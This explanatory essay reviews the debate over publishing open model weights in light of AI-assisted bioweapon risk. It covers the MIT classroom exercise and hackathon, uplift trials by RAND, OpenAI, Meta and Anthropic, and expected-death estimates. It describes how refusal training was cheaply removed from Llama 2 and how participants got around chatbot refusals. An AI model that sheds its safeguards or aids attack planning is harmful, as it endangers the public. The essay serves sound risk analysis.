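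The framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits, as its designers acknowledge, and it doesn't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It also gives no answer when evidence on marginal risk is missing, as it was in biology. Kapoor and colleagues wanted policymakers to consider further intervention once researchers had reduced the uncertainty, if the marginal risk proved significant. Seger and colleagues wanted them to act beforehand, because a harmful release can't be undone. This may be the deepest disagreement between the two papers, and better sourcing would not have settled it. Waiting for proof could mean waiting for an attack, but putting the whole burden of proof on the developer could block almost any release, since nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never help a terrorist.

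### Ease of access

A researcher who had co-written the second MIT exercise joined the discussion of *Propaganda or Science* and conceded that the exercise should have included a comparison with web search. But the researcher thought the substitution test rested on a misunderstanding of why people use language models. In the researcher's view, a model is useful because it works like a cheap expert who can explain a difficult paper or adapt an answer to what the user already knows. The researcher asked whether sceptics would bet that models would have roughly no effect on drug development or biology in the next three to ten years, and said that those who wouldn't needed to explain why weapons were different.

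The underlying claim is that easier access changes behaviour even if every fact is public. Most people could find a bread recipe in a library, but more of them bake when one comes up on their phone. *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism*, a later essay, makes the point in terms of cost. A cult in Oregon carried out a successful biological attack long before language models existed, so the capability is a matter of degree, and what matters is how much a model lowers the cost.

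1a3orn replied with a thought experiment in which nobody invented a good internet search engine until 2020. Alarmed biologists could then have written that search engines simplify information for non-experts and spare them from hunting through printed journals, and that ease affects behaviour. They would have been right, but hardly anyone would have banned search engines. The example shows that making information somewhat easier to get isn't enough to justify a ban, though it leaves open whether doing so causes harm. Search engines may well have helped a few dangerous people and been worth it anyway.

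Another commenter, who favoured open source, thought that "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" was a losing argument, because AI was becoming useful for nearly everything, as paper and electric light were. This commenter wanted evidence that AI helped weapon-makers more than it helped people in general. Someone else asked instead whether a model helps attackers more than defenders. That is probably the better comparison, because an epidemic could outweigh much ordinary usefulness.

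### Practical skill

The blocker test depends largely on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. A commenter with a degree in molecular biology thought most barriers to a biological weapon were of this kind. The commenter suggested that a would-be terrorist would do better to enrol in an undergraduate microbiology course, and that anyone able to follow a model's complicated instructions could probably have found them elsewhere.

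The MIT researcher remembered learning laboratory work differently. The most common questions were about which method to use or how to check that a step had worked, not how to hold the equipment, and a beginner would normally ask a senior student. A model might answer many of these questions. On this view, some of what people call tacit knowledge is advice that nobody has bothered to write down.

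Righetti interviewed a range of experts and found that they disagreed about how hard the laboratory work is for someone without a doctorate. In early 2026 the Federation of American Scientists reported that experts still listed tacit knowledge and patchy biological data among the reasons it is hard to measure what AI adds.

In 1a3orn's numerical illustration of the blocker test, knowledge makes up 0.1% of the difficulty and something else makes up the rest, so a model can remove only the 0.1%. This treats difficulty as a single sum, like the hours a job takes, but many of Righetti's interviewees saw a series of separate barriers. Suppose one would-be attacker in a hundred gets past the knowledge barrier, and one in a hundred of those can do the laboratory work, so one in 10,000 succeeds. If a model removes the knowledge barrier completely, one in a hundred succeeds, even though the laboratory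 work is no easier.

So a model can matter a good deal even if information is not the main obstacle. But how much it raises the success rate depends on the share of people stopped by a lack of knowledge. If that share is only one in ten, removing the barrier would raise the rate by about a ninth.

### Current and future models

Much of the dispute arose because critics mostly attacked the idea that existing models were dangerous, while most proponents were worried about future models. In a footnote, Seger and colleagues wrote that they did not claim existing models were too risky and made no prediction about the next generation. They asked only that developers assess the risks and be willing to withhold a model if the risks outweighed the benefits.

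When commenters pointed to this footnote, 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the distinction, but answered that the footnote made the recommendation almost a tautology, because nobody wants to publish a model whose risks outweigh its benefits. 1a3orn also found an earlier passage where Seger and colleagues called it "prudent to assume" that the next generation could be capable enough to pose specific extreme risks. The two passages can be reconciled, since people can prepare for something without predicting it. A legislator reading the paper would still have struggled to tell whether the danger was one year away or ten.

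Both sides were careless. One commenter complained that open-source supporters kept ridiculing a claim "nobody serious" was making, that a little chatbot with a library's worth of information could cause a global disaster. Others replied that one of the MIT researchers had just said the release of Llama 2 had harmed everyone on Earth.

People who wanted restrictions also rarely said which future models they would allow. Seger and colleagues left this to standards that developers, governments and open-source communities would work out together. This uncertainty was a large part of the worry for anyone building a business or a research programme on open weights. 1a3orn expected any limit to tighten over time, and would have been less worried if the AI safety movement had promised to push for limits that rose as models proved safe. A supporter of caution answered that not knowing where the limit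 should be is a reason to find out before an irreversible release.

A few people proposed limits on which models developers could release openly. One commenter suggested letting developers publish models up to roughly the level of GPT-4. To publish a more capable model, they would have to show that they had kept dangerous scientific material out of its training data.

Arguments that relied on the weakness of current models would stop working if the models kept improving. In 2025 Anthropic announced that it could not rule out its new model, Claude Opus 4, significantly helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded with an essay, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* He thought open release would probably become harmful once models could make AI research progress about 1.5 times faster, or could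 survive and copy themselves without human help. But he would not campaign against publishing a model that helps amateurs make biological weapons, even though he expected its publication to kill a great many people.

### An estimate in deaths per year

Greenblatt estimated an expected toll of around 100,000 deaths a year, averaged over possible futures, most of which contain no attack. He reasoned that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and that open models of this capability would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". His baseline was a world with no such open models and with good safeguards on closed ones.

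The calculation multiplies the added chance by the number of deaths. With exactly 0.1%, the result is 30,000 expected deaths, so "somewhat" has to account for a factor of about three to reach his 100,000. That requires either a chance of about 0.33% or an average toll well above that of COVID-19. The second is possible, because a few enormous pandemics can pull up the average.

| Added chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
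|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 30 million | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 30 million | 30,000 |
| 0.33% | 30 million | about 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 million | 100,000 |
| 1% | 30 million | 300,000 |
| 0.33% | 2.5 million | about 8,000 |

The added chance is the least certain input because it depends on how many people would try. A commenter objected that terrorists have many cheap ways to kill large numbers of people and rarely use them. Greenblatt agreed that potential bioterrorists are few, but did not think anyone could be confident that none would make a slightly competent attempt. He also worried that one famous incident could inspire others, as mass shootings seem to.

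Defences lower the estimate by reducing the risk. Greenblatt guessed that leaving virology data out of a model's training might cut the risk to a half or a third, which would bring 100,000 deaths down to between 33,000 and 50,000. He thought much better checks on DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of capability. The estimate depends just as much on which other models attackers can use. If an equally capable open model is already in circulation, releasing another adds very little risk, and if half of all attackers could get the same help from a poorly guarded closed model, the figure halves. Because released weights cannot be recalled, the deaths would recur every year until defences catch up, and 100,000 a year would total half a million over five years.

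To weigh the harm against the benefits, Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, with some allowance for the wider economic damage of a pandemic. This puts the yearly cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset it, open release would have to add roughly 0.1% to 1% more to economic output than the same model would add as a closed service, and he doubted that it could. But the method can support either side, depending on the added chance assumed. If that chance is 0.01%, the cost drops to between $3 billion and $30 billion, and the economic benefits might well be larger.

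Greenblatt himself narrowly favored release, for a different reason. His main fear is that people will lose control of far more powerful AI systems, and he expects about 20% of humanity to die from this and related causes. Open weights help outside researchers study how to make AI safe, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. By his figures, lowering that 20% by only 0.01 percentage points would save about 800,000 lives in expectation, or eight years' worth of the biological deaths.

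The conclusion therefore depends on a very small effect that nobody knows how to measure. A commenter argued that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and mostly worked with much smaller ones, so they would keep most of the benefit even if nobody published the most dangerous weights. Greenblatt replied that the size of the benefit was quite uncertain. He did not recommend open release either, and called it "a large tax in blood".

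### From capability tests to risk estimates

Greenblatt offered his 0.1% as a judgement, which he believed was similar to that of experts in the field. Righetti, who works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, tried to build such a figure from parts. He considered only attackers acting alone or in groups of up to five, and only contagious viruses. His model has six inputs:

- how many people there are with a given level of training
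- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- what share would get past practical obstacles and the police
- how many would try in a given year
- how likely a released virus is to start an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

He estimated the inputs separately for about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees and 200 million others. The evidence came from past attacks, natural epidemics, interviews and forecasting surveys.

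The method is meant to turn test results into an estimate of risk. Suppose a randomised trial found that AI raised the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus from 1% to 11%, and another test found that it also helped them produce a satisfactory plan of attack. In Righetti's model, the number of people able to make a virus would rise from 89,000 to 981,000, the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000. If AI could also help discover new dangerous viruses, expected deaths would reach about 52,000. The ranges are wide, with the 14,000 estimate running from about 1,000 to 305,000.

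Some of these figures don't match a simple multiplication. Multiplying a 0.15% chance by his central estimate of 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 expected deaths, but he reports 2,000 because he ran many simulations with varying inputs and took the middle result.

The model also shows how the reply about ease of access could matter. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 if AI only raises the graduates' success rate in the laboratory to 10%, and below 33,000 if it only makes them more willing to attack, so that one in a million tries each year. If both change, expected deaths pass 100,000. An AI model that makes an attack look feasible, and so leads more people to try, could therefore do much more harm than a test of laboratory skill would suggest.

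Righetti's estimate of 12,000 additional deaths is within a factor of ten of Greenblatt's 100,000, partly because their differences on the two main inputs offset each other. Righetti's added chance of an epidemic, nearly 0.9 percentage points, is several times Greenblatt's, but his death toll of 2.5 million is a twelfth of Greenblatt's 30 million. Righetti also leaves out larger groups and other weapons, so he regards his figure as closer to a lower bound for biological risk as a whole.

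Righetti had six specialists and five experienced forecasters review the work. In their middle estimates, the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Some of the individual ranges did not overlap. The reviewers had read his draft, which probably pulled their answers towards his. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger survey whose respondents had not seen his figures. Righetti found their answers roughly similar to his own for the scenario with new viruses.

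None of these numbers is specific to open weights. Righetti estimated the risk before any safeguards are added, so that decision-makers could see how much safeguards would help. Because people can remove an open model's refusals, this estimate is the better guide to its risk, less whatever data filtering and outside defences achieve. But it still compares a world with such AI to a world without it, and the marginal risk of publishing weights would be smaller to the extent that closed models already give attackers the same help. Righetti recommended targeted measures, such as data filtering and restricted access to the riskiest capabilities, which he compared to making seat belts compulsory instead of banning cars.

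## Two MIT exercises without a comparison group

Righetti's method needs results from controlled trials, and nobody had published any by the autumn of 2023. Apart from Anthropic's confidential tests, people who warned about open weights relied mostly on two small exercises. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the MIT Media Lab and an affiliate of SecureBio, organised both with colleagues. Participants tried to get chatbots to help them plan a pandemic, and neither exercise had a comparison group that used only the internet.

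### The classroom exercise of June 2023

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-hour exercise in an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. Students without a science background and some of their instructors formed three groups of three or four people. Anyone with graduate training in science did not take part. Each group shared one computer and could ask GPT-4 up to 25 questions. The groups could also use many other chatbots, some closed and some open.

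The chatbots named four viruses that specialists regard as pandemic threats. They outlined how laboratories produce such viruses, pointed to published methods, and gave advice on materials and outside help. They seldom refused. Two groups sometimes needed workarounds, which they found online, and the third met no refusals. Soice and colleagues concluded that developers' safety training was inadequate. They did not discuss what this meant for open weights, but if closed chatbots answered so freely, publishing a model's weights removed less protection than it seemed to.

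In their abstract, Soice and colleagues wrote that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified". The body of the paper was more cautious. Only one of the four viruses was certain to cause a pandemic if someone released it, and people without scientific training could not obtain that one. The other three were much less likely to cause one. Chatbots could not yet take a non-expert through the whole process of reliably causing a pandemic. Soice and colleagues attributed this mainly to how little the public knows about which viruses would spread, not to any weakness of the chatbots. An hour of conversation could not test that explanation, because nobody tried any laboratory work and the students ran out of time before they could ask a chatbot to guide them through a method. The researchers also noticed that the chatbots had left out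 an important requirement for one of the viruses.

Soice and colleagues called their work "a qualitative classroom exercise" and wrote that they had no detailed records or repeated prompts, so they relied on what each group reported at the end of the hour. The students had heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics earlier in the course, so they probably knew better what to ask than most beginners. They could also use search engines on their own devices. It is therefore impossible to tell how much the chatbots contributed to the students' results, or how the students would have done without them.

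Soice and colleagues did not recommend banning open weights. They wanted outside experts to evaluate every new model larger than GPT-3 before the public could use it, and suppliers to screen all orders for synthetic DNA. They also suggested that developers leave the most dangerous publications out of their training data. Their preliminary estimate was that removing less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all of the risk. That suggestion suits open models particularly well, because users who strip away a model's refusals still can't extract information it never learned.

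### The hackathon of October 2023

The second exercise dealt with open weights directly. Seventeen people, whose knowledge of biology ranged from college to graduate level, spent one to three hours trying to find out how someone could obtain and release the virus behind a historical influenza pandemic. They questioned two versions of Llama-2-70B, the largest of the models Meta released in July. One was the standard version. The other, nicknamed "Spicy", had been trained further to stop it from refusing, and that training also included virology papers. Participants had to make their pretended bad intentions as plain as possible, and could search the web for papers the models suggested.

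Esvelt's group graded the participants' chat logs against a checklist of the information a person would need, which the group had privately worked out from public sources. The standard model usually refused to help, but the altered one gave some participants nearly all the key information. No participant obtained enough, though one came close.

False answers and invented references wasted much of the participants' time. Where someone got stuck, the researchers questioned the altered model themselves to see whether it could have supplied the missing information. They reported that it could guide a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes, provided the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. A critic replied that anyone able to do this would already be close to an expert. That seems right for Llama 2 in 2023, but the condition matters less as models make fewer mistakes.

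The researchers stressed that the alteration cost only about $200, compared with millions of dollars to train the model. If computing for the Llama 2 family cost about $6 million, as Kapoor and colleagues estimated, the alteration cost one thirty-thousandth as much. Tristan Harris had told senators the month before that similar work cost $800. At either price, a stranger could cheaply undo refusal training that a developer might have spent heavily on.

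### What a comparison of two models can show

The hackathon showed that an altered copy of Llama 2 would answer malicious questions that the original refused, which supports the premise that a model's refusals can be removed after its weights are released. Without a comparison group that used only web search, it could not show that either version was more useful than searching the web. The participants also searched the web, so the hackathon could not separate what they learned from the models from what they learned elsewhere.

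The gap between the two copies was probably also wider than it would be for a real attacker, who has no reason to announce his plans. In the June exercise, one group went the whole hour without a refusal, using chatbots that included closed ones. But a real attacker would have months rather than three hours and could learn from failed attempts, so the hackathon may well have underestimated what a patient person could get out of the altered model.

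An internet-only group would have helped, but with so few people it would not have settled much. If another 17 people had used only web search and none had found everything, at least five of the people with the models would have had to find everything for a standard statistical test to show a difference. None did, so a count of successes could not have shown any uplift, however badly the other group performed. The researchers would have had to compare how many checklist items each person found, a finer measure that they already had the means to calculate.

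### Liability and insurance

Esvelt's group accepted that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the point where publishing them did more harm than good, but they were certain that later models would. They wrote that avoiding the spread of weights appeared necessary. They didn't propose a ban on publishing weights, but they wanted a law making developers of frontier models liable for catastrophes.

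Under their plan, lawmakers would set a threshold of deaths or economic damage. If a model with published weights contributed to a disaster above that threshold, its developer would be liable, regardless of who carried out the attack or whether the developer had been careless. Owners of nuclear power plants already bear similar liability. A developer would also be liable if an employee leaked the weights or an outsider stole them. Anyone who published weights would need insurance to cover this liability and would face severe criminal penalties for not having it.

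The researchers thought ordinary liability would not reach the company that trained a model. Even under the European Union's draft AI Act, they expected the blame to fall on the unknown person who had altered the model and republished it. Compulsory insurance would also spare the government from deciding which models were dangerous. Insurers would want outside experts to test each model, and would charge very little for one with no dangerous biological abilities. A commenter on *Propaganda or Science* preferred the plan to a ban for this reason.

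1a3orn thought the plan amounted to a ban that didn't sound like one, and predicted that if the government had required such insurance for open-source software in 1995, programmers would never have released 99.9% of it. That comparison is a bit unfair, since the proposal covered only developers of frontier models, which hobbyists do not train. Someone else worried that insured developers would attract lawsuits whether or not they were at fault, because the policy would prove that they knew of a risk and could afford to pay.

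The insurance would have been very hard to price, because insurers usually rely on past losses and no one had ever used a language model to start an epidemic. If a pandemic costs $10 trillion, a fair annual premium is $1 billion for a model that adds a one in 10,000 chance of a pandemic each year, but $1 million for a model that adds a one in 10 million chance. In 2023 nobody could have shown which figure was closer. The researchers allowed for a cap on liability, as American law provides for nuclear accidents. A cap would make the risk easier to insure but leave the public to bear any losses above it.

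The plan was also one-sided because it applied only when a model's weights got out. A company whose closed model gave an attacker the same help through its own website would have owed nothing. The chatbots that rarely refused the students in June included closed models.

### Tracing the citations

By October, policy writers were already using the classroom exercise as evidence. 1a3orn audited the paper by Seger and colleagues and found that, besides background material and statements from OpenAI and Anthropic, its biological citations led to two scientific papers about language models and biological misuse. One described the classroom exercise. The other, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), was an overview with no experiment of its own. It argued that language models could lower the barriers to misuse by making existing knowledge available to more people, and cited the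 classroom exercise for part of this argument. It suggested that a chatbot might have helped some past weapons programmes overcome their mistakes, but left open how much better chatbots were than search engines at teaching such things.

Apart from the companies' own statements, the experimental support consisted of a single one-hour classroom exercise. Seger and colleagues cited it twice, once for the claim that models could reduce the expertise needed for risky research and once for the claim that they could materially assist the development of weapons. A statement from a meeting convened by Helena Biosecurity, a project of a think tank, also cited it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited it for a stronger claim, that systems like ChatGPT could give step-by-step instructions for creating deadly pathogens. That went beyond what Soice and colleagues had reported, since their students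 never got as far as asking for such instructions. Someone who read the claim in four documents could easily have mistaken it for four separate findings.

The audit also had weaknesses. 1a3orn believed that a non-expert could easily find most of the alarming information from the classroom, but based this on "a handful of Google searches" made after reading what the students had found. Because 1a3orn already knew the answers, these searches were a poor substitute for a control group. 1a3orn had also picked the Seger paper partly because AI policy experts had supposedly praised it. A commenter pointed out that all four experts were among its co-authors, and one of the co-authors added that none of them had called it good or thoughtful. But the same co-author accepted that the criticism of the biological literature was valid.

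### The revised paper and its authors' replies

Critics pointed out almost at once that the hackathon had no comparison group. They also complained that the researchers had trained their altered model on public virology papers and then blamed the model, not the papers, for the information it produced. On 1 November the researchers posted a second version of their paper. According to *Propaganda or Science*, they now stated that the virology training had taught the model nothing, and that it behaved much like a model that had only had its refusals removed. 1a3orn objected that they had run no experiment to compare the two, so readers couldn't tell how they knew this.

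The new statement may still have been true, since Llama 2 could have learned from the same papers during its original training. 1a3orn argued that if further training on virology papers teaches a model so little, developers could leave virology out of a model's original training and then safely publish it. This doesn't quite follow, because further training might add little to a model that already knows the subject but a great deal to one that doesn't.

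The researchers also changed their abstract's warning about releasing model weights, from "advanced foundation models" in an early version to "future, more capable foundation models" in a later one. One of them explained that the reactions had shown they had not made the distinction clear enough. The same researcher was quite unsure whether Llama 2 helped an attacker more than Google did, given how often Llama 2 misled people.

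The co-author who had defended the exercise in the comments on 1a3orn's essay, posting as a_g, said the team had discussed an internet-only group before the hackathon and decided against it "for various reasons", which a_g did not list. a_g conceded that the exercise needed such a group and that the paper did not establish that current open models significantly raised the risk from non-experts, but maintained that more capable open models, which would invent fewer facts, would widen access to pathogens. The team was considering running an internet-only group afterwards, which was still possible because it had published so little of the checklist's contents.

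1a3orn had asked what the experiment was for if the conclusion was about models that did not yet exist. a_g conceded that the team could perhaps have made the same case without it, but thought policymakers would have found it less clear, because the paper could then only have reported that specialists had got a model to describe a route they already knew, and that they expected this to work for beginners too. On this account, the hackathon was partly an illustration. But no result could have counted against the message. Even if all 17 participants had learned nothing, the researchers could still have said that the next model would do better.

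A SecureBio employee who was not speaking for the team agreed with 1a3orn that the papers did not show that current models were dangerous. The employee thought there was "some confusion including among the authors" about whether the papers were supposed to show this.

### Evidence too dangerous to publish

The same employee had argued that biosecurity researchers hold back some of their evidence because publishing it could help an attacker. Both papers reflect this concern. Soice and colleagues decided to publish because they thought the viruses a reader could obtain were unlikely to cause a pandemic. The hackathon team left out the detailed chat logs, offered to consider requests for more of them case by case, and printed a main figure that was almost blank. One commenter found the figure hilarious, but a complete one might have helped an attacker.

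1a3orn thought it extraordinary for a democracy to pass laws based on secret evidence. The employee disagreed, citing laws on spying and nuclear secrets, which often depend on what intelligence agencies know. But legislators on the relevant committees can see classified material and question the people who produced it, whereas nobody had a comparable right to inspect the files of SecureBio, a private organisation. Secret government evidence can also be wrong, as another commenter pointed out, citing Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction.

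People who worried about AI also had doubts about secrecy. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish complained that calling "Info hazard!" ends a discussion by decree, since the reasons for silence may also be too dangerous to share. They thought that people who could not explain their reasons for censorship, or agree on principles for it, had a serious problem. Jeffrey Ladish took the risks of open models seriously and warned about the LLaMA leak within days.

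The employee tried to limit how much the case depended on secrets by setting it out in steps. The first was that models without safeguards would soon meet 1a3orn's two tests, if they did not already. The others were that safeguards might prevent the harm, that people could easily remove them from published weights, and that liability would encourage developers to find safeguards that lasted. As far as the employee knew, only the first step drew on information that was hazardous to publish, but it was also the step the open-source side disputed most.

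Secrecy also justifies less than its defenders sometimes suggested. The danger of publishing can't explain why the hackathon had only one group. The dangerous parts were the checklist, the routes and the models' answers. The researchers could have kept the checklist private and still published how many items people found with a model and how many others found with a search engine. Those two numbers would be almost no use to an attacker.

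1a3orn also wanted researchers to explain how they thought language models affected the overall risk of a biological attack, and what result would persuade them that the models added nothing to it. They could do this without revealing how to obtain any virus. The SecureBio employee welcomed the suggestion, thought researchers could safely measure the risk with more thorough tests than the hackathon, and said they would be "very excited" to see the hackathon repeated with a group that had no language model.

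## Trials that compared AI users with internet users

Neither MIT exercise included a comparison group that had only the internet. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND and the AI company OpenAI each published a study in which some people had a language model as well as the internet and others had only the internet. Meta and Anthropic later ran similar tests on their own models. These were all desk studies, but in 2025 a nonprofit called Active Site tested the question in a laboratory.

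### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly divide people of similar background into an internet-only group and a group that can also use a chatbot. If participants could choose their group, the most skilled might all pick the chatbot, and their results would make it look more helpful than it is. Random assignment spreads such differences between the groups, though less evenly when the groups are small. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time. To keep the internet-only group from using language models, researchers must now also block the AI summaries that search engines show above their results.

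Experts then score the work without knowing who had the model, because a judge who expects AI to help may mark AI-assisted work generously. Careful researchers also register their main outcome measure in advance, so that they can't pick the most striking result afterwards.

Luck alone will produce some difference between the groups. In the wardrobe example, six of ten people finished using web search alone, and nine of ten finished when they also had a carpenter on the phone. If the carpenter made no difference, the same 15 people would have finished anyway, and a random split would put at least nine of them in the carpenter's group about 15% of the time. This probability, 0.15, is the p-value. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if its p-value is below 0.05, so the wardrobe trial would not count as evidence that the carpenter helped.

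A small trial can also miss a real effect. Its statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. In Active Site's laboratory trial, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had expected 18.8% of internet users and 40.4% of AI users to complete the main task (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). At those rates, a trial with 75 people in each group would have about 14 successes among internet users and 30 among AI users, and it would find a significant difference nine times out of ten.

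The work was much harder than expected, and only five of the 76 internet users succeeded. At that rate, a model that doubled the odds of success would produce nine or ten successes among the 77 AI users. A difference that small could easily arise by chance, and a trial of this size would detect the effect only about 36% of the time. For the difference to be significant, 13 AI users would have had to succeed. A null result, meaning no significant difference, is therefore good evidence against a huge effect but not against a moderate one.

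### Planning an attack on paper

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, reports RAND's study, in which twelve teams of three people played malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company, and wrote plans for a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One of the three had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023, which RAND did not name. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member, compared with one to three hours in the MIT exercises.

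Four biologists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 to 9. RAND multiplied each plan's biological and operational scores and took the square root. A plan that scored 9 for operations and 1 for biology would get 3 instead of the ordinary average of 5, since an attack with unworkable biology would fail however good the rest of the plan was.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
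|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with model A scored 0.12 points higher on average than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams with model B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). None of the twelve plans was good enough to carry out. The best scored 5.11, and a plan needed at least 7 to be rated satisfactory.

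The trial had only four teams per group, though, so its results can't settle much. Scores for model A alone ranged from 2.37 to 5.11. With that spread, the model would have had to raise scores by roughly 1.8 points, about half the internet-only average, for the difference to be statistically significant. Mouton and colleagues thought who was on a team probably mattered much more than whether it had a model.

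A more serious limitation for the dispute over open weights was that model A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. Model B answered more freely, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. Someone with a model's weights could remove the refusals, so the study provides little evidence about what an altered open model would have added.

RAND noticed the difficulty and added a team skilled at getting round safeguards. That team scored 5.24, the highest score. However, only four experts judged its plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The researchers also found that the team's biology score came from careful reading of scientific papers, not from the model. Two other teams, which knew little about biology or AI, also had access to models and scored 2.12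 and 1.25. No comparable team had only the internet, so it is impossible to tell whether the models helped them.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of the time, but they had not measured how far beyond. RAND's press release went further and said language models did not increase the risk of such an attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought this claim might be an overstatement, because the study covered only the writing of plans.

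### OpenAI's disputed footnote

OpenAI ran a larger but shorter trial, described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use GPT-4. Participants had up to five hours for five research tasks written by Gryphon Scientific, the firm that had tested Anthropic's models. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so that nobody would learn a complete route to a weapon. Graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

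The students had the ordinary GPT-4 and spent some of their time trying to get past its safeguards. The experts had a special version that didn't refuse, so it was a reasonable stand-in for an open model with its refusals removed. On ten-point scales, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI described this as "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

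Whether the difference in accuracy was statistically significant depended on how OpenAI did the statistics. Running more tests makes it more likely that at least one will seem significant by chance, so OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual p-value limit of 0.05 by the number of tests. With ten tests, for example, each would need a p-value below 0.005. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and so made no correction.

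Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the result in the footnote was the right one, not the headline finding. The study was meant to find out whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, so in his view there was one obvious test and no need to correct for multiple comparisons. This is a good objection, but it would be stronger if OpenAI had registered total accuracy as its main measure beforehand, as Marcus wanted a follow-up study to do.

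Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He pointed out that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to the 1 in 32 chance of five coin tosses all landing tails. But the same people did all five tasks, so if luck had put slightly better researchers in the GPT-4 group, they would probably have done better on every task. He also noted that on one task four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, against one of 25 without it. Luck would produce a gap at least that large about 17% of the time, and he had picked that task from several.

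OpenAI accepted part of the criticism in advance. It wrote that ordinary statistical methods are designed to avoid false alarms, but that in a safety test, missing a danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm.

Both sides could use these two studies. Kapoor and colleagues cited them in early 2024 to argue that the evidence did not establish a marginal risk from open models. OpenAI had also found dangerous information online more easily than it expected, which was consistent with Zuckerberg's reply to Harris. Because bioterrorism was still rare, the company thought that laboratory access and expertise were more likely to be the obstacles. Marcus read the same scores as a warning, and added that nobody yet knew whether open models without guardrails would be more useful to attackers than commercial models with them.

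### Meta's test before releasing Llama 3.1

Meta was the first of these organisations to run such a trial on weights it was about to publish. For its Llama 3.1 models, released in July 2024, it asked pairs of people to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack in six hours. The pairs had either no relevant training or a moderate amount. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), pairs in the AI group could use Llama with web search, tools for running code and a library of several hundred relevant scientific papers, whereas OpenAI had given GPT-4 no tools in its trial.

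Specialists scored the plans for qualities such as scientific accuracy and the chance of escaping detection. Meta found no significant uplift overall, for the largest model alone, or for biological attacks alone. It concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of increasing the danger from such weapons. These results supported a release much better than the sentence or two Meta had offered for Llama 2.

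Meta was reporting on its own product. It said that it had calculated how many teams it needed, but it published neither the number of teams nor their scores, so readers could not work out how large an effect the trial might have missed. Its account also did not mention removing the models' refusals. If the participants used Llama with its safety training intact, the trial did not test how much the model could help a determined attacker who removed that training.

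### Anthropic's trials and the burden of proof

Anthropic also ran several planning trials, and by 2025 it was drawing a different conclusion from them. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design of the Claude 4 trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial, although OpenAI and Meta had run such trials on earlier models.

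Anthropic had thus dealt with the refusals that spoiled part of RAND's study, and outsiders had marked the plans. But the groups were tiny, and the public could not read the plans. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) later called the uplift in Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 notable. In separate tests, specialists saw "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process with Claude Opus 4, according to The Stack. They also found that the new models made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers from succeeding.

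In May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at Level 2. Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Opus 4 had been better than earlier models at advising novices in internal tests. Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional. It did not claim to have shown that the model was dangerous, but said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Ho and Berg (2025) quoted that statement in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, then asked whether the company's evaluations supported the decision.

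RAND and Meta had treated the risk as low because they found no proof that a model helped, whereas Anthropic added protection because it found no proof that its model did not help enough to matter. Under these two rules, identical scores from the same 20 people could lead to opposite decisions. Anthropic's precautionary rule is easier to follow with a closed model, since a company that was too strict can relax its filters later. With an open model, following the rule would mean not publishing the weights.

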